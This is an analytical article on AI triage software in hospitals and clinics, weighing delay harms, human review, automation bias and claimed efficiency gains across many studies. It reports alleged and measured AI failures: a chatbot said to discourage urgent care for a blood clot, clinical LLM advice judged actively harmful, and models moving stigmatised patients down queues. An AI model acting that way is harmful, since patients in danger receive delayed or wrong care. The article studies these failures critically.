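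De Luca, Suryapranata and colleagues (2004), in *Time Delay to Treatment and Mortality in Primary Angioplasty for Acute Myocardial Infarction*, followed 1,791 heart attack patients who had a blocked artery reopened. After adjustment for age, sex, diabetes and earlier procedures, each extra 30 minutes between the start of symptoms and treatment was associated with a 7.5% higher relative risk of death within a year, with a plausible range of about 1% to 15%. Most outpatients with chest pain aren't having a heart attack, but software can do great harm by offering a next-day appointment to someone who is.

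Giant cell arteritis, the disease that the woman with the headache may have, can take a patient's sight within days. Patil, Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Fast track pathway reduces sight loss in giant cell arteritis*, studied an English hospital that began seeing suspected cases urgently. Permanent sight loss fell from 37% of patients to 9%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the new pathway may have attracted milder cases, so speed probably explains only part of the drop. Even so, the drop is far larger than the effect a few days' delay would have on outcomes for most cancers.

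A hospital therefore can't judge its software by the average delay it causes. The average could be four days because every patient waited four extra days without harm, or because most had no delay and the one with arteritis waited three extra weeks.

### Did AI cause any of this?

Neither the coroners nor HSSIB attributes any of the English cases above to AI. The causes were a missing alert, unanswered messages, an accidental cancellation, and staff who made a reasonable but wrong assumption. A coroner has, however, criticised the triage software that emergency call handlers use. *Coroner raises concerns about ambulance triage of drug overdose* (Bone, 2026) reports her warning that the algorithm should take account of how much of a drug a person has taken, as well as which drug. Any software that works through a fixed list of questions can have a gap like this, whether or not it uses AI.

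The most serious allegation about AI comes from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, where the family of Rebeca Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, says an AI-generated score understated how ill she was. In May 2026 the state introduced Core-MG, which sets the order of the public queue for consultations, tests, operations and hospital beds. Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*, a government announcement from March, had promised that AI would help staff triage cases and manage transfers between hospitals. Molina, who had complications from gallstones, waited five days in a small hospital for an intensive care bed about 186 miles away, according to IBTimes UK. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports that she died hours after reaching intensive care.

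Molina was an inpatient, and her family's account is unconfirmed. According to Agência Minas, the system makes a first classification and doctors then reassess every request. Other causes are also possible. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports that the city of Juiz de Fora sued the state in June, arguing that officials had failed to transfer the old system's data properly. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that at a public hearing in July, a prosecutor said the system held inconsistent information about which hospitals could perform which procedures. At the same hearing, a doctor who allocates beds said that patients had already gone to hospitals unable to treat them and that staff had received too little training. The state's representative said the state would look into the prosecutors' reports.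 Testing the family's claim would require Molina's score, any changes the doctors made to it, and the records of patients who got suitable beds before her.

A 55-year-old Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. This too is an allegation, and it concerns a general chatbot that no hospital had set up to triage patients.

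The same limit applies to the best-known warning about medical chatbots. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the US patient safety organisation ECRI, ranks them first for 2026. ECRI chooses its hazards from incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests, according to its *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026*, so a high rank doesn't mean a high number of injuries. It tested only common general chatbots and deliberately left out those designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking is therefore a good reason to worry about patients who ask ChatGPT whether to go to hospital, but it provides little evidence about a hospital's own booking assistant.

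None of these sources establishes that an AI routing decision injured an outpatient, but this is only limited reassurance because probably nobody would have recorded such an injury.

### Why so few incidents appear in the records

In October 2024 a British health minister told Parliament that safety incidents related to online consultation tools were "very rare", according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2024). Three months earlier, HSSIB had also found few such incidents in the national records, but staff at the practices its investigators visited described cases of actual or potential harm and acknowledged not always reporting them. The 2026 investigation looked at advice requests, of which GPs and their colleagues sent over 8.5 million between 2023 and 2025. Formal reports of harm were again few compared with the number of incidents clinicians described in conversation,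 and HSSIB concluded that it couldn't determine how large the risk was.

Routing errors are especially easy to miss. A nurse who gives the wrong drug may see the reaction within minutes, but if software sends a patient with cancer to the wrong clinic, a doctor at another hospital may find the cancer months later and will probably record a late diagnosis without knowing that software was involved. HSSIB's 2024 investigation found that some online tools already gave triage advice from AI, and that staff had a mixed understanding of what it did and how accurate it was, so they could hardly report it as the cause of a mistake. In Minas Gerais, prosecutors said they couldn't obtain the number of patients who had died while waiting for a hospital place.

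ECRI extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 to help fill this gap (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Reports may now rise even if the software gets no worse. Someone must still suspect the software before reporting it, and that is least likely when a patient simply arrived late.

### A rough estimate

Since the records can't supply the number of injuries, a hospital has to estimate it:

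harm = urgent cases × share missed × share not rescued × share injured by the delay

"Rescued" means somebody corrects the mistake before it does harm. The imaginary hospital from earlier, whose software misses 40% of urgent patients, sees 20,000 new outpatients a year, of whom 1,000 are urgent. In this example, staff or patients catch half of the misses in time, and the delay seriously injures 10% of the other missed patients. All these numbers are invented.

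| | Urgent cases | Missed | Not rescued | Injured by the delay | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20 |
| Shorter routine waits | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 8% | 16 |
| Better follow-up | 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 8 |
| Lower threshold for flagging | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Lower threshold and better follow-up | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2 |

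The hospital has almost no control over how many urgent patients arrive. It can shorten routine waits, but that takes money and staff, and would hardly help patients whose diseases cause harm within days. The share missed is the easiest term to change because the hospital can lower the threshold. In the earlier example, this required 167 extra reviews per 1,000 patients, which here means 3,340 a year, or about 220 for each serious injury prevented. At five minutes each, the reviews would take roughly 280 hours a year. That seems well worth it, provided that staff do review the flags. If every flagged patient gets an early slot without review, the false alarms will delay the urgent patients, and the share injured will rise.

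Better follow-up has a smaller effect in this table, but it also helps patients the formula leaves out. A more sensitive threshold would not have helped Richard Moss, because nobody processed his referral. A hospital that already loses referrals should probably fix that before it adjusts its software.

The estimate is very uncertain because hospitals rarely know how many missed patients they rescue. If between 20% and 80% of missed patients go unrescued, and the delay seriously injures between 2% and 20% of those, the starting estimate ranges from about 2 to 64 serious injuries a year. Anywhere in that range, a threshold change that cuts misses by three quarters also cuts the estimate by three quarters, as long as the other terms stay the same.

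### Would people do better?

Staff miss urgent patients too, and the figure of twenty injuries a year should be judged against that. The best large measurement comes from emergency departments. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 departments of one Californian health system, where nurses used a standard five-level scale. The nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all patients and over-triaged 28.9%, judged by the care patients went on to need. They missed about a third of the patients with high-acuity illness (sensitivity 65.9%).

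With a miss rate of 34%, the estimate above gives 17 injuries, close to the software's 20. The comparison is loose, because emergency patients are sicker and the researchers worked out the correct level afterwards from records. An emergency nurse can also look across the waiting room and correct her mistake, which probably makes rescue much more common there than among outpatients waiting at home. Still, the comparison shows that a hospital shouldn't measure software against a nurse who never misses anyone. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which emergency nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with an AI tool.

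Delays in the present outpatient system also harm patients. HSSIB's 2026 report describes a man with epilepsy whose GP asked a neurologist for advice after he had repeated seizures. A month passed without a reply, so the GP sent an urgent referral, which received no response for over six weeks. The man had a seizure at home and died while still waiting. The coroner noted several factors, including both delays. Most advice requests in England get a first reply within two working days, but in May 2026 about 15% took longer than ten days. GPs made around 300,000 requests in February. At that volume, roughly 45,000 requests a month would take longer than ten days.

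Software could help a great deal here because it can read every message when it arrives, at any hour. Even a crude search for "breathing" would have picked out Allan Hamilton's email within seconds, though somebody would still have had to act on it. For a practice with a three-day backlog, an imperfect program that puts the most worrying messages first is probably safer than a careful nurse who reads them three days late.

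On the other hand, software repeats its mistakes. A tired nurse may overlook one patient's scalp pain but ask the next patient about it. A program that gives scalp pain too little weight will underrate the urgency of every patient with arteritis who uses it until somebody notices the pattern. Developers can then fix the fault for all patients at once, which is harder with nurses, but when the disease is rare, it may take years to accumulate enough cases to reveal the pattern.

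### Who bears more of the risk?

An average also hides differences between patients. In HSSIB's 2024 investigation, investigators met people who couldn't use their practice's online tool because they struggled to read it, didn't know the language, or couldn't afford a smartphone or internet credit. Some practices told them to ask a relative or friend to fill in the form. But a patient may not want her son to read about her bleeding, and a woman whose husband hurts her can't safely report it through him.

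Translation helps only partly. Tools that offered it didn't cover every language patients spoke, and some developers left it out because a mistranslated symptom could itself be dangerous. Patients filling in a blank box have to know which details are important, while a list of questions gives them more to read. NHS England found, in research that HSSIB cites, that the number of questions had the greatest influence on how usable patients found a tool, and that long lists were hardest for people with low literacy or little digital confidence. Extra chatbot questions can uncover danger signs, but they may also drive away some of the patients who have them.

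Patients who do get through may still fare worse. HSSIB's 2026 report mentions early research suggesting that the advice scheme may delay specialist care for people from minority ethnic groups and deprived areas. In Minas Gerais, the prosecutor said that people without identity documents were hard to register in the new system, but the state denied this. Patients can also be disadvantaged by what is already in their records. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment using real records from two US emergency departments. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models whom to see first. Across 221,556 tests, adding a single stigmatising detail to the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

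These disadvantages multiply. Suppose that 200 of the imaginary hospital's 1,000 urgent patients have trouble with the form. The software misses half of them because they leave out symptoms, and 80% of those missed go unrescued because they also find it harder to telephone and complain. Among the other 800, the software misses 37.5%, and 40% of those go unrescued. If delay injures 10% of the unrescued patients in both groups, the hospital still has 20 serious injuries a year, but 8 of them are among the 200 patients who have trouble with the form. Their risk of serious injury is 4%, compared with 1.5% for the other 800.

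A telephone line or a reception desk would help many of these patients, but only if they know they can use it. HSSIB found patients in several parts of England who believed their practice would no longer see them unless they went online, and some had stopped asking for care.

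## What does human review catch, and what does it miss?

Human review corrects a mistake by triage software only if the case reaches a person and that person notices the mistake. If software flags 85% of urgent patients, a nurse who reads only the flagged cases and recognises 80% of the urgent ones will find 68% of all urgent patients (0.85 × 0.80). She would find 80% if she read every case to the same standard. So a hospital that has her read only flagged cases will miss more urgent patients, unless the flags make her attentive enough to make up the difference.

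### Two thousand messages from real patients

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, measured how often software escalates the right cases. They used 2,000 text messages that Medicaid patients sent to a care network in Virginia, Washington and Ohio between 2023 and 2025. These are primary care messages, but hospital clinics face much the same problem. Three physicians read each message without seeing the software's predictions or, at first, one another's answers. They judged that 165 messages (8.2%) contained a hazard, such as a child's overdose, a problem in pregnancy or a cardiac symptom.

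The researchers set a target in advance of at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for software that works without a physician. None of their 13 tools reached it, nor did any of 217 ways of pooling the tools' answers or any of 156 pairings in which both tools had to flag a message. The best-balanced combination had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

The tools included three current LLMs instructed to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. The researchers also tried them on 41 test messages written by physicians, 27 of which contained a hazard.

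| Model | Sensitivity, physicians' messages | Sensitivity, real messages | Specificity, real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% |

When shown eight similar messages with the correct answers, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught every hazard in the messages physicians had written. On real patients' messages, which were shorter and used far more slang, the same kind of examples made both models worse, at 21.8% and 26.1%. A hospital that tested either model only on cases written by its own doctors could easily conclude that the model was ready to work alone.

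The test put the LLMs at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask the patient anything and answered only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't lower the threshold for flagging a hazard. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that telling the models how serious it is to miss an emergency might have helped. But the three physicians agreed closely about which messages were hazards, so a trained reader could apparently see the danger.

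The patients averaged four emergency department visits a year, about four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid, and only 8.5% were children, compared with nearly half of Medicaid enrollees under 65. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients. Their employer matters because the paper recommends, as a first screen, either a program from a system already in use or an equally sensitive alternative. In its cautious setting, that program flagged 91% of the messages and caught 93% of the hazards, while flagging 91% of the messages at random would catch about 91% of the hazards.

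### What do staff save if they still read most messages?

Two settings met a weaker target meant for systems where clinicians review whatever the software flags. One uses a simple statistical model that weighs the words in a message. In the other, clinicians read every message that at least two of the 13 tools flag.

We can convert these into hours by assuming that each message takes two and a half minutes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that physicians at one academic hospital took about this long to answer a patient's message (157 seconds without an AI draft and 153 with one). All figures in the table are per 1,000 messages.

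| What clinicians read | Messages read | Hazards among them | Positive predictive value | Hazards left unread | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 82.5 | 8.3% | 0 | 41.7 hours |
| Messages flagged by the simple model | 729 | 70.5 | 9.7% | 12 | 30.4 hours |
| Messages flagged by two or more tools | 878 | 77.5 | 8.8% | 5 | 36.6 hours |

The simple model's positive predictive value is 9.7% (70.5 ÷ 729), only slightly above the 8.3% of all messages that contain a hazard. Reading the 729 messages it flags leaves 12 hazards unread, compared with about 22 if a clinician read 729 messages at random. About one in every 23 messages the model does not flag still contains a hazard.

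The simple model saves 11.3 hours and leaves 12 hazards unread, while the other setting saves 5.1 hours and leaves five unread. In both cases, about one hazard goes unread for each hour saved. Judging a message could plausibly take only one minute when nobody has to write a reply. The clinic would then save only 23 minutes per unread hazard, which few clinics would knowingly accept.

Even these savings may not exist, because Basu and colleagues didn't measure clinicians' time. They had already removed messages that were only about bookings, bills or repeat prescriptions, so each remaining message described a symptom or asked for care. Somebody presumably has to answer those messages whether or not the software flags them. They also seem to have picked the simple model's threshold using the same 2,000 messages they tested it on, which would make its result look slightly better than it should.

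The software could be more useful for deciding what to read first. The more tools flagged a message, the more likely it was to be a hazard:

| Tools that flagged the message | Messages | Hazards | Share that were hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 4 to 6 | 386 | 49 | 13% |
| 2 or 3 | 1,250 | 76 | 6% |
| 0 or 1 | 244 | 10 | 4% |

If clinicians read the messages in this order, the first quarter would contain nearly half the hazards. They would still read every message, so the clinic would save no time, but many of the patients in danger would hear back sooner. Clinicians would reach the ten hazards at the bottom last, so a clinic with a backlog of several days would need to limit how long any message could wait.

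### Accepting the software's mistakes

The calculations so far hold only if clinicians recognise every hazard they read. They are less likely to do so when the software has already made a recommendation, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, an LLM built into the records software advised clinicians during visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the records from 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115. The harmful recommendation appeared in the final record in 67 of those cases, so clinicians kept it out in only 48, or 42%.

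The clinicians didn't accept every suggestion, since they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Some may also have planned the harmful treatment before the software suggested it. A review of old records can't rule that out, but a randomised trial that showed the bad advice to only half the clinicians could. The tool also did some good. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final version fully removed. That is more than the 67 harmful recommendations that got through, though a simple count gives a minor risk the same weight as a fatal one.

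Clinicians' approval of an answer is also a poor guide to its quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions didn't correlate with the quality of the citations. A hospital that judges its software by doctors' satisfaction may learn little about the software's mistakes.

An American emergency nurse named Hart caught a mistake, according to distilinfo. After an AI alert went off for a patient, the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and refused, because her kidneys were already damaged and the fluid could have filled her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, until a physician stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

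Hart looked at the patient and got information that the software apparently lacked. A nurse who checks flagged messages at a desk has only the text the software has already processed. Hart also had to resist a colleague as well as the software. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes nurses who saw an imperfect product become policy, and in such a hospital a nurse needs much more confidence to disagree.

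### Ignoring the software's good advice

Staff can also make the opposite mistake through alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many false ones. With a positive predictive value of 9.7%, a clinician reading flagged messages would see about nine false alarms for each hazard. More than a third of the time, ten flagged messages in a row would contain no hazard. If she began to skim and recognised only 80% of the hazards in the flagged messages, she and the simple model together would miss 26 hazards per 1,000 messages instead of 12.

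Some clinicians stop consulting the software altogether. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, which uses several LLMs to suggest diagnoses and treatments to physicians, in the emergency department of a large hospital. According to a one-line summary from *Nature Medicine*, the hospital integrated it safely, but use declined steadily over four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, blames exhaustion and argues that accuracy doesn't help if tired doctors stop using the tool. Not opening a tool is slightly different from alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss its warnings, but the patient loses the second check in both cases.

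Clinicians sometimes keep using an LLM well after its introduction. At Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, they used it in 47% of visits eight months after it was introduced, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Some bypassed it because they felt confident about the patient's complaint. That may save time on simple cases, but clinicians who are confident and wrong need the check most and are least likely to ask for it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* found that 18 of 28 senior physicians in a one-month hospital pilot used an LLM daily and five stopped using it. For most of the month, that LLM only looked up documents in the patient's record. Doctors may be more willing to keep using software that finds something they need than software that comments on their decisions.

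Penda tried to make its warnings harder to ignore. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a later version of the tool that ran automatically and rated decisions green, yellow or red. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could then leave the decision unchanged. Penda tracked how often visits ended with a warning still red, and showed each clinician their own rate and how they ranked among their colleagues.

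Ranking clinicians by how many warnings they leave red probably gets more warnings read. But a clinician who rightly overrules a mistaken warning also leaves it red, which lowers her ranking. A ranking meant to reduce alert fatigue could therefore encourage automation bias. It would be fairer to have a senior clinician first decide which red warnings were correct, and count only those.

### Losing the ability to disagree

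Reviewers can catch mistakes only while they can still do the job themselves. A nurse who has spent years approving a program's urgency ratings may find it hard to rate urgency herself, and a trainee who starts with the program may never learn how. Nobody seems to have measured this effect among triage staff, so for now the claim rests on expert opinion. At a conference in October 2026, Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, warned that doctors could gradually lose the ability to think without help. Shahaf (2026), in *"בני אדם טועים יותר"*, reports Shelly's proposal to leave one step of each decision to the doctor.

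הדר (2026), in *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* ("First interpret it yourselves, then turn to AI"), reports similar fears from a health conference a month later, where senior figures warned that trainees' skills were eroding and that doctors could become a rubber stamp. Following the rule in the title should protect against automation bias as well as loss of skill, because doctors form their own opinion before seeing the software's output. But it doesn't save them any thinking time, and saving that time is often why the hospital bought the software.

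### Nurses who can overrule the software

The largest study of triage software in real use comes from three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that Taylor and colleagues compared the six months before each department introduced a triage tool with the six months after, covering 176,648 patients.

The tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses a random forest, an older method than an LLM that combines the answers of many decision trees. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and way of arriving to estimate three risks: needing intensive care or dying in hospital, needing emergency surgery, and being admitted. It converts these risks into an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and within seconds shows the nurse the level and the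 reasons for it. The nurse records whether she agrees and assigns her own level.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses put a smaller share of patients in the two most urgent levels, yet identified more of those who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital, so they seem to have become better at sorting patients, not just more or less cautious. The sickest patients waited over two hours less for transfer to critical care. The median stay in the department fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of that drop to the tool after adjusting for other changes.

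A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, but the three departments started at different times between 2021 and 2023, so a single outside event is a less likely explanation. Some of Levin's co-authors work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. Taylor and colleagues also didn't follow patients after they left the department. This gap is important because nurses moved many more patients into the least urgent levels, and the study would not have counted one who went home and collapsed two days later.

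Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. One explanation is that following the advice improved their decisions. Taylor and colleagues offer another, that those who usually agreed were better nurses who could tell when the advice was good. If so, requiring everyone to follow the tool would help the weaker nurses but lose what the better ones add.

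Adding a nurse's opinion to a program's prediction doesn't always improve it. In six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system, nurses and a prediction program each forecast whether patients would need admission, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The program was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, and combining the two was no better than using the program alone. However, admission is a narrower decision than urgency, and the nurses gave only a yes or no, which contributed less than a specific observation such as "dialysis catheter" would have.

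Some reviewers are also less accurate than the software they review. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the urgency levels that nurses and chatbots assigned to about 1,500 children with those that physicians assigned. Nurses chose the same level as the physicians for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT-4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. If these nurses had replaced every chatbot rating they disagreed with, they would on average have made ChatGPT's results worse and Grok's slightly better. To judge whether review will help, a hospital therefore needs to know its staff's error rate as well as its software's.

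### A physician watching every chat

Live supervision is the most cautious form of review. Google used it when it first tried AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, with real patients at a Boston hospital's primary care clinic. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, report that 100 adults with new, non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE by text before their appointments. A physician followed each chat by video call and shared screen, and could stop it if the patient was in immediate danger of harming themselves or others, became seriously distressed by the chat, might come to clinical harm, or asked to end it.

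The physicians didn't stop any of the chats, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of problems. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. The patients had already booked non-emergency visits and were younger than the clinic's usual patients, so few were likely to reveal an emergency. The four criteria also might not cover a subtle omission, such as failing to ask a woman with a headache about her scalp.

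Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. This design can show whether patients will complete the chats, whether a physician can supervise them and how often she intervenes. Doctors said the chats helped them prepare, and patients' attitudes to AI improved. But without patients who had an ordinary visit, the study can't show that AMIE made care safer, faster or better.

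The lack of a comparison group also complicates the diagnostic results. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. AMIE tended to be more accurate when the final diagnosis rested only on the doctor's judgement than when a test or specialist had confirmed it. Those cases may have been easier. But the doctors had received AMIE's summary before the visit, so some may have settled on a diagnosis partly because AMIE had suggested it, and their agreement would then have counted as a success for AMIE.

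A physician who watches a whole chat could have taken the history herself. Live supervision is a sensible precaution for a first trial, but a clinic that kept it up would need more physician time than before. Google has also explored having a physician review the conversation afterwards. This takes less of the physician's time, but she can't step in during the chat.

### Read everything, the flags or the disagreements?

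Having reviewers read everything is safest if they stay alert and keep up with the queue. This saves little or no labour, but software can still improve the process by changing the order in which they read, as the Medicaid figures show.

The more work staff save by reading only flagged cases, the more cases no one reads. In the Shenzhen reception trial, nurses checked about 3% of the chatbot's answers. Among the Medicaid messages, a clinician who relied on GPT-5.5's flags would read about 153 of every 1,000 messages, but she would not see 56 of the 82.5 hazards in those 1,000. The lower workload makes reading only flagged cases tempting to managers.

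A third option is to run two models and send people the cases on which they disagree, since disagreement should mark the difficult ones. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Basu and colleagues' figures imply that Claude and Gemini disagreed on 279 of the 2,000 Medicaid messages, of which 46 were hazards. Both models found no hazard in about 1,711 others, but 116 of those were hazards. Claude also flagged nearly every message that Gemini flagged, and adding Gemini caught no further hazards.

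*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* reports more encouraging results for part of this approach. Agreement between two models was reliable when both recommended self-care, but not when both recommended an urgent review by a clinician. Wrong agreement on urgent review mainly wastes staff time, since a clinician would read those cases anyway. A clinic could use the self-care finding to leave some messages unread, but there are reasons to doubt that it would hold elsewhere. Nearly half of the 300 test questions were self-care cases, which makes agreement on self-care more likely to be right. The reference answers also began as another LLM's labels. Two researchers checked these labels and changed 38% of them, but if they missed some of that LLM's mistakes, the tested models would look more accurate than they are.

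Disagreement between a person and a program is probably more useful, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a Riyadh emergency department where a physician triaged each patient as usual and a research assistant gave the same patient's details to ChatGPT. If the two differed, a consultant judged the case without knowing what either had decided. The physician's rank and ChatGPT's confidence therefore could not sway the consultant, so this arrangement guards against automation bias better than asking somebody to approve an answer on a screen. It improves safety but saves no labour, because every patient needs a full human assessment and disputed cases also need a consultant. It also misses any patient whose urgency the physician and ChatGPT both underrated.

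## Do the claimed efficiency gains hold up?

Staff need time to check and correct the software's work. A hospital therefore saves time only if the software saves more minutes than it adds elsewhere, but many published claims are based only on the minutes saved. For example, a consultation may be shorter because the patient did more of the work beforehand.

The best outpatient evidence comes from Tao and colleagues' trial of PreA, the history-taking chatbot, at two teaching hospitals in western China. Between February and April 2025, researchers approached patients in waiting rooms and randomly divided those who agreed into three groups. One group used PreA alone on a phone, another used it with help from a medical assistant, and the third saw the specialist as usual. The analysis covers 2,069 participants, about a fifth of them relatives or other carers, and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines.

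PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It questioned each patient for about nine turns, then wrote a report with the patient's history, up to three possible diagnoses and recommended tests. For patients in the usual-care group, the specialist got a report with only age and sex.

### Whose minutes?

Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes with usual care and 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, a reduction of 28.7% (plausible range 23% to 35%). But timing began when the doctor and patient started talking, so the reduction does not account for the patient's time with the chatbot or the doctor's time reading the report.

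| Minutes per patient | Usual care | PreA alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient using the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 | +3.51 |
| Doctor reading the report | 0.07 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 | −1.27 |
| **Doctor's total** | 4.48 | 3.39 | −1.09 |
| **Patient's total, without waiting** | 4.41 | 6.65 | +2.24 |

The doctor saved about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%, a real gain that would add up to 27 minutes over 25 patients. Each patient spent over two minutes more on the visit's work, but this was little burden because they were sitting in a waiting room anyway. The average may understate the effort for some people, since the trial excluded those who had a psychological disorder or couldn't communicate by mobile phone.

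Results were almost the same for patients who had an assistant's help. Their consultations averaged 3.17 minutes, after 3.48 minutes with the chatbot. The two PreA groups' average consultation times differed by two seconds, and chance could have shifted that difference by about 16 seconds either way. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can work without staff. This matters for efficiency because an assistant who stayed for the whole chat would spend three and a half minutes to save the doctor about one. However, the assistants offered mainly technical support, so the result shows that patients could manage the phone on their own. It is not evidence that a chatbot is safe without medical supervision.

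### Did the doctors see more patients?

Doctors in the trial saw 28.54 patients per shift, 15.3% more than the 24.76 seen by comparable doctors outside it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on consultation length. Each doctor's PreA and usual-care patients waited in the same queue, so the researchers couldn't measure patients seen per shift by comparing the randomised groups. Instead, they paired each of 80 participating doctors with a non-participating doctor of the same specialty, seniority, sex and age group who worked the same shift.

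Matching removes only the differences that researchers match on. Doctors who agree to join a trial may already be quicker or more popular than their colleagues, and a team that recruits in waiting rooms has a reason to choose doctors with long queues. Counting the same doctors' patients before the trial would help rule this out. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 3% to 27%.

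The minutes saved do not easily explain the difference. The 1,380 patients who used PreA averaged about 12 per doctor, so each doctor saved roughly 13 minutes over the whole trial. Seeing 3.8 extra patients takes 13 to 17 minutes. That saving could explain the extra patients only if nearly all of a doctor's trial patients came in a single shift. If they came over two shifts, about half the increase would need another explanation. Tao and colleagues argue that 15.3% may be an underestimate, because at most two-thirds of a doctor's patients used PreA, but they acknowledge that doctors can control their own pace.

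Patients of participating doctors waited 33.5 minutes on average, barely less than the 34.7 minutes for patients of matched doctors. Tao and colleagues present this as evidence that participating doctors saw more patients without making them wait longer. But for this comparison they chose a different set of doctors, who saw the same number of patients per shift as the participants. The result therefore shows only that patients of equally busy doctors waited about equally long, not what would happen to waits if PreA let a doctor take on 15% more patients.

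### Ratings, notes and a published critique

Two of the trial's three main outcomes were ratings. Patients rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5 after using PreA alone and 3.44 with usual care. Doctors rated how much the report helped them coordinate care 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it, when the report gave only age and sex. Almost any structured history would seem more useful than that. Basu (2026) also points out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that patients knew whether they had used the chatbot and that doctors could easily tell from the report.

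Basu, who also led the study of Medicaid messages described earlier, objects to calling the doctors' result a 113% increase. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same five answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the rating would rise from 0.73 to 2.69, an increase of 268%, although no doctor had answered differently. It is clearer to say the rating rose by about two points.

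Tao and colleagues acknowledge the lack of blinding and offer three replies: the recorded times and the ratings point the same way, doctors' notes didn't differ between the groups, and usual-care consultations were about as long as is normal for such hospitals. The normal length makes it unlikely that doctors prolonged usual-care consultations. The recorded times are less reassuring. Opinions of PreA don't affect how a consultation is timed, but a doctor who knows that the trial is about saving time may end the consultation sooner when she has a full report.

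To check for automation bias, the researchers used notes on 876 patients to train a program to tell which patients had used PreA. It did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments were also similar, so PreA apparently didn't save time by making doctors order fewer tests. Tao and colleagues see this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's suggestions. Basu considers it weaker than a direct record of which suggestions each doctor accepted, changed or rejected.

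The result might also change in ordinary use. The researchers showed doctors the report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting it into their notes. A hospital would probably put the report in the electronic record, where it could save writing time but would be much easier to copy.

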